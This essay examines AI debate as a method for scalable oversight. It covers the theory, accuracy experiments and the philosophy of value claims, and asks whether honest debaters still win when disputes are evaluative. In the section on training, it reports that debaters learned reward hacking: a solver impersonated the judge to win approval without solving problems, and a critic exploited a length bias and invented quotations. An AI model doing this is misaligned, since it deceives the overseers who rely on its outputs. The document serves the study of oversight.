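# Does honesty keep its advantage in AI debate when the dispute is about values?

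## How AI debate works and why lying is supposed to lose

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, reads the exchange and names a winner. The verdict is the training signal, so over many debates each system learns to argue in whatever way wins. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed the method in 2018. They hoped that truthful arguments would win, because a capable opponent should be able to expose a lie more easily than the liar can defend it.

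Developers need such a method because they rely on human supervisors to teach AI systems what people want, and some tasks are hard to supervise. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much help a supervisor can give. For some tasks, such as labeling pictures, she can show the system what to do. For others, she can't do the task herself but can recognize success. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, for example, but almost anyone can tell whether it landed one. In the hardest cases, she can't judge the result even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many small choices, and it might compute hundreds of statistics on different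 subgroups and then report the most surprising. Even an expert would struggle to catch that by reading the finished paper. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work *scalable oversight*.

One remedy is to have a second AI system look for the flaw. But the critic can also be wrong or invent a flaw, so somebody has to check the criticism, and then check that check. Irving and his co-authors reasoned that continuing this series of checks leads to a debate.

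### The game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "choose the debater who said the most useful true thing".
5. Each debater receives a payoff that depends only on the verdict, and one side's gain is the other side's loss.

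Game theorists call a game with such payoffs *zero-sum*. The authors considered and rejected rewarding both debaters when both seemed honest. Nobody has a definition of honesty ready for the scoring system to use, so debaters who could both be rewarded might settle on lies that sound consistent with each other. Under zero-sum payoffs, Bob always has a reason to expose any lie Alice tells.

Unlike in a school debating contest, nobody assigns the sides, so a debater who thinks the opponent's answer is right can give the same answer. A debater can win by finding a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, without rebutting the rest. The debate happens mainly during training. Once the system is in use, it can stop after the second step and just answer the question.

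"AI safety via debate" bases the usefulness of debate on a central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper adds that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical matter. Where it does hold, the hope is that training will push both debaters towards telling the truth as convincingly as they can, since neither could then do better by switching to a lie. Honesty's advantage is the tendency of the honest side to beat an equally skilled opponent because of what it defends.

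Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, define honesty as giving correct answers. Under this definition, a debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer and argues for it is dishonest, while defending the truth only to win still counts as honest.

### Why one line of argument can stand for all of them

The full case for an answer to a hard question is usually too large for any judge to read. Each reason invites objections, and each objection has replies, so the arguments form a branching tree. A debate shows the judge a single path through that tree.

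Suppose Alice's answer is right and she can meet any objection. If Bob is good at choosing objections, he raises the one that gives him the best chance, and if he loses with that one, he would have lost with the others. So the judge learns something even about the lines of argument that nobody pursued. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching professionals play Go. An amateur who cannot evaluate the moves can still count the score at the end, and the winner of one game is probably the better player. This inference depends on skilled debaters. Irving and Amanda Askell warned in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that if debaters are bad at predicting which arguments will win, they will overlook important ones and the answers will get worse.

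Buhl and colleagues split the matter into two questions. Both concern a hypothetical procedure that opens every branch of the debate and asks a judge about every path, which would take far too long to run. The first question is whether the short debate reaches the same result as that procedure, and the second is whether the procedure's result is true. Good debaters help only with the first, because their skill can bring the short debate closer to the full procedure but can't change what the full procedure would conclude.

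On the first question, Irving and colleagues had a theorem from computational complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they take. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time. Its running time may grow like the square or the cube of the length of the question, or some other fixed power, but it may not double with every added symbol. On its own, H can settle only the questions it can work out for itself. With one AI system to propose a solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find and easy to check. With two systems in opposition, the question becomes whether Alice has an opening statement *x* that survives every reply *y* Bob could make:

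∃*x* ∀*y* : H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Here *q* is the question and 1 means the judge rules for Alice. Each extra turn adds another "there is a move such that, for every reply". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question and both sides play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE. This class contains every yes-or-no question that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

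The theorem is meant as an analogy. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never errs. It also lets the designer choose a suitable judge for each problem, so it doesn't show whether a particular person would be suitable.

### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the problem of counting prime numbers. In a small version of the problem, there are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice says there are seven. The judge can add, and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to check the whole range.

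The rules require Alice to divide her total between the two halves of the range before Bob makes his choice. If she gave the true counts, four and two, the judge would see that they do not add up to seven. At least one half must therefore contain a false count. Suppose she puts the extra prime in the upper half. Bob picks that half, Alice has to divide her count again, and they go on:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides it | What Bob picks |
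|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

Alice has now claimed that 9 is prime. The judge divides 9 by 3, and Alice loses. If she had hidden the extra prime elsewhere, Bob would have challenged her count there, and she would have ended up claiming that another number was prime when it wasn't. If she had said six at the start, she could have given a true count at every step, and none of Bob's choices would have led to a false one.

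Alice has to give her counts before Bob chooses a half. Otherwise, she could report that half truthfully and put the lie in the other.

Doubling the range adds only one round. For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes a hundred rounds, and the judge still tests a single number at the end. The fastest counting method cited would need about 2⁵⁰ steps, or a quadrillion. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measured the saving for a related procedure, in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a single step that is wrong. For a computation built from a million elementary logic gates, their bound is about 23 bits for the judge to read, some 20 to identify the disputed gate and three to check it.

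### What the example depends on

Alice loses because four things are true of prime counting, and none of them is guaranteed elsewhere.

The correct answer does not depend on the judge. There are six primes up to 16, so Alice's answer of seven is false before anyone has argued about it. Later theory relaxes this a little. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) use the example of drafting a legal contract, where human judgement defines what counts as correct. They model that judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns a verdict on any question. The same question always gets the same verdict, or at least has the same probability of a yes. Human judgement can therefore determine the correct answer, but the debaters' arguments must not be able to change it.

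Next, the falsehood has to reappear in some part. Correct parts cannot add up to a wrong total, so Alice has to repeat her lie in every round. Addition is unusually favorable in this respect, and Irving and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether the method gives the right result when considerations combine in less simple ways. Bob also has to be able to find the false part. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a case in which he cannot, because the liar offers a long argument that both debaters know is flawed but neither has the computing power to locate the flaw. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it can save a liar under the original rules, which require Bob to point to a specific false part.

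Much of the theory since then has tried to repair this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power reliably beats a liar with unlimited computing power, but only on problems that careful step-by-step reasoning would have solved. Li and colleagues cover a wider class of problems. In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice reports that two thirds do. If the claim is false, no more than half do, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Those make up at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting, so checking a few of them at random will probably catch her. But if she reports 50 supporting papers out of 99, one mistaken paper overturns the result, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it. Their rules let Bob win by showing that Alice's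 argument is this fragile, which forces her to rely on arguments that can survive a few errors.

The debate must also narrow to a claim the judge can check unaided, such as "nine is prime." Irving and colleagues use a coin flip to show what happens when it doesn't. Both debaters see how the coin landed, the judge never does, and they argue over heads or tails. There is a right answer and one debater is lying, but the debate is useless because the liar can contradict the honest debater with equal confidence and the judge has no evidence for judging between them. A very small amount of reliable evidence can change this. In another of their games, only the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but each may reveal one pixel to the judge and cannot falsify it. One says a certain spot is the cat's green eye, the other says it is a blade of grass, and they narrow the dispute until a single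 pixel can settle it.

Finally, the judge has to rule correctly at the endpoint. Suppose the judge thinks that 9 is prime, a mistake people sometimes make with odd numbers. Alice now wins by answering seven, and a debater who truthfully answers six loses, because the opponent can steer the argument to 9, where the judge will rule incorrectly. Training would therefore teach both systems to say seven. The debate settles the total by settling a dispute about one number, so a mistake about that number produces a wrong total, however skilled the honest debater is.

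Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to cancel out during training. They worry about systematic errors, where judges lean the same way, so adding more judges does not help. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell offered the intuition that debate would improve the verdicts of judges above some threshold of quality and worsen the verdicts of those below it. They said they did not know whether people are above that threshold.

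### When the claim is that something is better

The claim that a number is prime is factual because its truth does not depend on which outcomes anyone prefers or approves of. An evaluative claim is a claim that something is better, worse, acceptable or unacceptable. Many questions people want to ask an AI system involve both kinds of claim. Irving and Askell made this point about training data, where an answer to "is this better or worse?" depends partly on facts and partly on values.

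In a hypothetical dispute over a new reservoir, Alice says the town should build it and Bob says it should not. If Alice claims that the water will cover 20 houses and the true figure is 40, Bob can challenge her much as he did over the primes, street by street if necessary, until the judge checks a map. But they could agree on the 40 houses, the cost, and how many people will get a secure water supply, and still disagree about whether the loss is acceptable. Bob can then keep dividing Alice's case into parts without finding a false number. The smallest point in dispute may be another value judgment, such as whether any water supply justifies moving people who do not want to go, and the judge has no obvious way to look that up.

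OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the paper *AI safety via debate* described debaters as narrowing a disagreement to ever simpler factual disputes, and listed value-laden questions among the things still to test. Irving and colleagues granted that a reader could believe debate works in the cat-and-dog game and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

Most later work has dealt with factual questions. Buhl and colleagues explicitly exclude questions that involve value judgements from their safety argument. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), experimenters have, with one exception, used questions with a known answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained debaters on mathematics, cautions that subjective questions lack an "objective truth anchor", so an AI judge may find it much harder to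 tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. Holland, Zhu and Xue point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that even when the verdict on a factual question is correct, debaters are free to choose which true things to mention and how to frame them.

In the reservoir case, the debaters agree on every figure, so that choice may be most of what they have left to work with. Which of the four conditions fail when the claim is "this outcome is better"? Does honesty keep any advantage without them?

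## How large honesty's advantage is on factual questions

Researchers have been measuring honesty's advantage on factual questions since 2018, and their results give a baseline for disputes about values. In the most favorable experiments, judges side with the honest debater between 84% and 89% of the time. In others, debate makes no difference to judges' accuracy, and in a few it makes them less accurate.

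### What experimenters measure

Most experiments use questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. One debater argues for each answer, and the experimenters compare the judge's verdict with an answer key. *Judge accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the key. If the debaters always defend different answers, judge accuracy equals the honest side's win rate, and a judge who tosses a coin scores 50% on average.

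High accuracy does not prove that debate helped, because the judge may have known the answer already or might have learned as much from one adviser. Researchers therefore also report the gain over a comparison, such as the judge's own answer before the debate or *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback, where a person rates the output of a system that knows more than they do. In that paper, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

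That rule makes consultancy easier to beat. An AI system that must defend a wrong answer in half its sessions is a poor adviser, so debate may improve on it more than on an assistant that argues for whatever it thinks is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with the second kind of assistant, a setup known as open consultancy.

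### When only the debaters have the evidence

The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, involved no language. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognize handwritten digits from a few pixels. Given six random pixels from the pen strokes, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Then two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing three pixels each, one supporting the true digit and the other a false one. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when the program supporting the false digit had to name that digit at the start, but only to 74.4% when it could change its answer along the way.

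Most of the lies that succeeded were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect their rules were the cause. Debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to a stroke, so the honest debater could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had a line.

Michael and colleagues used a more realistic task, with people in every role. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, read a science fiction story and argued over a difficult question about it. The judge had not read the story. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, so they could mislead the judge about what a passage meant but could not invent one. On average, the debaters revealed 3.5% of the story in each debate.

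Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. In a debate, an opponent can supply that evidence, but in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked or underused something in the story.

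With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, the gain disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less new evidence and seldom engaged with its opponent's points. It was also bad at lying, and judges did better when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). So we can learn little from the 2023 result about debaters that can argue well for either side.

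*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested stronger AI debaters. The story was again hidden from the human judges, who reached up to 88% accuracy. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as one would expect if persuasive skill helps the side with the evidence more.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

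Much of this advantage may come from hiding the passage from the judge. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the gain comes from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge weigh it.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, using AI judges weaker than the debaters. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges still did better with debate than with a consultant assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

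Elasky and colleagues looked for what separates the successes from the failures. Their tasks were competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution. A second copy, the critic, could agree or disagree with it, so neither copy had to defend an answer it judged wrong. A weaker model, which could see the full problem, then decided whether the solution was correct.

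The table shows the gain over open consultancy in points of macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and recognizing wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself in a sample of correct verdicts.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
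| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones, and the judge treated each criticism as something to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the critic had said. Elasky and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis because there were only five pairings. The first figure in the table falls to 7.3 points when the judge is given simpler instructions.

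Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting wrong solutions. On programming, a second consultant defending the solution did not help in the same way, because it added advocacy but no independent check. The back-and-forth contributed almost nothing, since judges who saw only the critic's opening statement did as well as judges who saw the rebuttals. If the critic gives an input on which the program fails, for example, there is little left to argue about once the judge has worked through it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the contest with a method in which the AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to points the judge can verify, and this also made judges more accurate.

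### When the judge already holds a belief

The judges of the science fiction stories began with no opinion about the answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people do have opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines did not work. The debated claims were specific (for example, that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones), and experts had checked them against journal articles.

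The debaters were two copies of GPT-4o. The experimenters gave them reliable sources supporting the true answer and misinformation supporting the false one, and both debaters could cite the material they were given. Judges could ask questions but had no access to the sources.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
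| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Consultancy left the mainstream judges less accurate than before. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who started out right, the judge stayed right only 49.3% of the time.

The comparison between debate and consultancy is less reliable than the rise within the debates. The consultancy sessions came first, and the researchers then picked 51 of their 68 participants to judge debates, favoring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. Among skeptics, debate's lead over consultancy was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges. As with COVID-19 claims, a consultant arguing for the right answer made judges more accurate and one arguing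 for the wrong answer made them much less accurate, while debate gave steadier results.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* studied debates about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in three short turns each, with no source text to quote from, so the judges had to rely on what the debaters said. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. One was that supersonic airliners had never existed, which makes several false claims about aviation history sound plausible.

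Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. With a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to mean much. The 16-point gain from debate is large, but the judges started below chance and finished not far above it. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%.

Some AI judges were more accurate after reading a debate, and others were less accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The experimenters also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief before they read the debate. When given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. The paper suggests that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and helps less when the judge has to give up an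 existing belief.

### When debaters train against the judge

All these experiments used debaters without further training, but debaters in training can learn what fools a particular judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested this on competition-style mathematics. One Gemini model learned to play both solver and critic, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The experimenters used the correct answers only to measure progress.

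Without a critic, the solver soon learned to win the judge's approval without solving the problems. Its reward kept rising as its answers got worse, and by late in training nearly all its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the experimenters trained directly on the answer key. The difference was bigger after the peak, when accuracy held up with a critic but declined without one.

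The experiment gives some direct evidence that truth pays. When the experimenters told the solver to give wrong answers, training taught it to ignore them and solve the problems correctly, presumably because correct solutions were easier to defend. (This happened without a critic as well.)

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favored longer text. Having a mathematically correct answer was not enough to protect the honest side from this bias. A critic that always wins gives no information about which solutions are right, so the researchers limited criticisms to 150 words, which restored the balance. Even then, when they weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations, and the judge often believed them. The paper concludes that with current models, debaters will probably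 learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Honesty could lose its advantage even with a judge who makes no mistakes, because a debater can use the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Paul Christiano described, in which neither debater can locate the flaw.

Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. Bob knows she is wrong because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its divisors. The judge doesn't know those tests and can only do division. Alice argues that the number has no divisor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. One of these statements is false, but neither debater has the computing power to factor the number and find out which, so Bob has to guess. They divide the half he picks in two, and he guesses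 again. He would need to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row to reach the divisor. He will almost certainly end up challenging a true statement, and the judge will do the division and rule for Alice.

The judge can't rule for Bob just because he says there must be a mistake somewhere, since a liar could say the same about a long argument that was sound.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras changed Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each part is true instead of naming the false one. Alice must then choose one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the example, Bob can give each half of the range a probability of about 50%. Alice can't win because she doesn't know where the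 divisor is and so can't show that he is wrong. Under the earlier rules, not knowing where the flaw was protected her.

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that the honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent, provided the argument is *stable*. An argument is stable, roughly, if small errors in the probabilities of its parts do not make a large difference to the conclusion. Many arguments are stable, such as those that rest on several independent lines of evidence, but an argument with a million steps that must all be right is not. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the method may be unable to establish it. The theorem assumes idealized debaters, and none of the experiments described here tests it. Elasky and colleagues say that the analysis of obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their short format.

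### What the answer key does

Even on factual questions, honesty's advantage depends on the debaters, the judge and the rules. The experiments differ in all three, but each has an answer key. A digit has a label, a program passes or fails its tests, and a puzzle has one correct grid. The experimenters use the key to tell which debater was honest, and they couldn't have calculated the percentages above without it.

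Most of the experiments also have evidence outside the debate that can expose the false side, such as a pixel, a passage in a story or an input that makes a program fail. Human judges ended up with the lowest accuracy in the debates about little-known science, where this evidence was weakest. That comparison is only suggestive, because those judges also started with the lowest accuracy. The answer key was less reliable there too, since the experimenters wrote the statements themselves and no specialist checked them.

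Experiments on moral or opinion questions need a substitute for the answer key. Michael and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem when debaters sometimes thought a question about a story had no clear answer. They told judges to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, which turned an ambiguous question into a factual one about what the writer had in mind. They note that this would not work for an AI system answering real users. The right reading of an ambiguous question would then depend on the user's situation, goals and values, and a debater might win by persuading the user to accept a reading that works against the user's own interests.

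## Kinds of evaluative claim and what could be false in each

When Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate, they explained it with a question about what someone should do: the judge asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then says the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind again and resigns.

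In the vacation example from "AI safety via debate", the question "Where should I go?" is evaluative, but the debaters' replies about the passport are factual. Alice says it won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali, Bob says expedited service takes only two weeks, and the judge can look up how long the service takes. Neither debater argues about how much warmth matters. Irving and colleagues leave that to the judge by assuming that she can rank any two destinations. On that assumption, two turns of perfect play are enough to find the best destination, because if Alice names any other, Bob can name a better one and win.

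*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* has a version of this debate that is closer to a dispute about values. One debater objects that Bali is far too hot, and the other answers that the judge prefers being too hot to being too cold. The judge knows better than anyone whether that is true. The philosopher Ruth Chang writes in *Hard Choices* that a person has "first-personal authority" over such matters. Someone who has just tasted two desserts, for example, can settle which tastes better to her.

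*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives two examples of questions on which a compelling lie might beat the correct answer: which restaurant to visit, and which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. A diner can settle the first by taste, but no judge has that authority over a public question like the second. The debaters may then have to argue about the ranking itself, which the vacation example took for granted. Whether an opponent can find anything false in that argument depends on the kind of evaluative claim.

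### Better by an agreed standard

Suppose a town has decided to build its reservoir wherever it can supply 10,000 homes at the lowest cost. "The northern site is better" then means that the northern site is the cheapest that can supply them. Bob can show this is false by finding an error in the estimates, or a cheaper site that Alice left out. The dispute can narrow to a price or a measurement that the judge can check.

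Many everyday evaluations are like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example "This is a good knife", which means that the knife is good in a particular respect. Chang calls the respect in which someone compares two things the *covering consideration*. Making Alice state hers helps the judge, because otherwise she might show that the northern site is the cheapest and then conclude that it is the best overall. But if Bob thinks the town should have cared less about cost, checking the estimates won't address his objection.

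### Acceptable, with no agreed limit

"Losing 40 houses is acceptable" implies a limit, but nobody has set one. Bob might show that the true number is 60, or point out that the town once rejected a road because it would have destroyed 30 houses. If the two cases are otherwise alike, Alice can't defend both decisions, but the judge still doesn't know which one was wrong.

The judge may be sure that losing one house is acceptable and losing 5,000 is not. To find the limit, Bob could ask about 20 houses, then 30, then 35, and keep narrowing the range. Unlike the dispute about primes, this one ends with a claim the judge can't test, such as "39 houses are acceptable and 40 are not". The debaters probably don't think one house makes the difference either.

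"Acceptable" is a vague word, like "tall", so it has borderline cases. Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* describes the philosopher Crispin Wright's proposal that claims about borderline cases are *quandaries*. We don't know what to say about a quandary or how to find out, and we have no reason to think there is a way of finding out. If a regulator set the limit at 25 houses, the judge would have an agreed standard, and Bob could show that 40 exceeds it.

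### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Calling an act "cruel", "selfish", "rude" or "reckless" normally condemns it, but also describes it. Philosophers call these words *thick* terms, in contrast to *thin* terms such as "bad" and "wrong", which describe little of what the person did. An act can be selfish only if the person gave herself some priority over others. So if Bob says the mayor is backing the reservoir out of selfishness, Alice can answer that the mayor's own house is among the 40 and that he gains nothing from the project.

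Philosophers disagree about whether facts can also prove such a charge. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that they can, because anyone who accepts that a remark causes offense by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. Since calling a remark rude condemns it, an evaluation would follow from a fact through the meaning of the word alone. If Foot is right, debaters could settle some evaluative claims just as they settle factual ones.

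The common reply applies the same reasoning to "lewd". Someone can agree that an act was an overt sexual display but refuse to condemn it because they reject the sexual morality behind the word. Foot's defenders can answer that a word can apply even if someone refuses to use it, since a dried plum is a prune whatever we call it. But even if the word applies, the judge may not share the attitude that usually goes with it. A laissez-faire capitalist might agree that a decision put the owner's interests first and see nothing bad about that. So Alice can use facts to defeat a charge of selfishness, but Bob may prove every fact behind the charge and still not persuade the judge that the mayor did anything wrong.

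### Better when standards conflict

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) sorts moral dilemmas by the principles that conflict. In some, a person must break either the law or a promise. Suppose a woman has promised to keep her brother's secret, and the law requires her to report it. A debater could remove the conflict by showing that she never made the promise or that the law has an exception for relatives. If neither is true, the debaters can agree on what she promised and what the law requires, and still dispute whether she should break the promise or the law. This is a *remaining value disagreement*, a dispute that remains after two sides agree on every relevant fact.

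Philosophers who believe in moral facts disagree about how often moral disputes rest on nonmoral facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), some think that people largely share basic principles and differ mainly about nonmoral facts. Others think that some moral disagreements are fundamental, and may attribute them to the distorting effects of emotion and self-interest. If the first group is right, debaters could settle most moral disputes by settling the nonmoral facts.

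If the second group is right, a debater might still point out that self-interest is distorting the judge's view. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* explicitly allows debaters to argue about the judge's biases. But a person can hold a correct view for selfish reasons, so exposing those reasons does not show that the view is false.

### Neither better, worse nor equal

Some options are hard to rank even for a person who knows everything relevant about them. In Chang's example, a diner tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and thinks that neither tastes better. She then adds whipped cream to the pie and finds that it tastes better. If the sorbet and the plain pie were equally good, the improved pie would be better than the sorbet. But if she still thinks that neither is better, the sorbet and the plain pie were not equally good. Chang calls this the *small improvement argument*.

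She separates three ideas that people often confuse:

- Two things are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures their value. We may still be able to rank them. No unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime achievement, but the achievement clearly adds more to a person's well-being.
- They are *incomparable* if they stand in no relation of value at all.
- They are *on a par* if they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. There is a difference in value between them, and it favors neither.

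Chang thinks that many hard choices, such as the choice between two careers, are between options on a par. She argued in *The possibility of parity* (2002) that this is a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that one of her arguments for parity, the chaining argument, works only because "is comparable with" is vague. *Value Relations* (2008) discusses a suggestion by Joshua Gert that makes parity less mysterious. Gert treats comparisons of value as claims about which preferences are required and which are merely permitted. Two options could be on a par because a reasonable person may prefer either.

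Suppose that Alaska and Bali are on a par as vacations. Then Alice's claim that Alaska is better and Bob's claim that Bali is better are both false, but a judge who has to choose between them will reward one. Her choices may also be inconsistent. She might turn down Alaska with a free hotel upgrade in favor of Bali, and then pick Alaska without the upgrade over Bali. She would end up with a worse vacation than one she had turned down.

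Irving and colleagues also let Alice answer that the two places are too dissimilar to compare with confidence. To defeat this, Bob has to find an advantage of Bali that holds up even when the judge considers everything in favor of Alaska. Irving and colleagues treat Alice's answer as an admission of ignorance, and want judges to reward it only if she can show that her ignorance is justified. Otherwise debaters could win by saying that nobody can know anything for certain. If Chang is right, though, Alice may not be ignorant of anything, because "neither is better" could be the correct answer.

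### What "false" means for a bare value claim

Suppose Bob says it is wrong to make people leave their homes for a reservoir. He does not appeal to an agreed standard or a limit, and the word "wrong" does not describe the project. Philosophers disagree about whether a claim like this can be false and what would make it false.

*Moral realists* hold that moral claims are meant to report facts, as "Nyx is a black cat" does, and that some of these claims are true. Many accounts add that the facts are objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates objectivity with a diamond, which would still be carbon if everyone thought otherwise but is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that price. For realists of this kind, moral facts are like the fact that the diamond is carbon, so Bob's moral claim can be false even if everyone agrees with him.

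*Constructivists* also believe in moral facts, but think these depend on people's attitudes, practices or institutions, as prices do. A moral claim is false if it does not fit them. One version relevant to debate appeals to the judge's considered judgment, meaning the verdict she would reach with full information, enough time and known biases corrected.

*Relativists* think that the truth of a moral claim depends on a particular person or group. Bob's claim might be true relative to people in the valley and false relative to people in the town. Relativism is compatible with objective moral facts, since someone could believe that different castes objectively have different duties. In a debate, the judge would need to know whose standards apply before she could say that Bob was wrong.

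*Expressivists* deny that value claims are attempts to state a truth. A. J. Ayer thought that someone who says "Stealing money is wrong" is doing much the same as saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. If so, Bob's claim is neither true nor false, and Alice can only look for errors in the factual claims he relies on. But expressivists have to explain why moral sentences behave like ordinary statements in many ways. For example, we can ask whether stealing is wrong, or reason from the assumption that it is.

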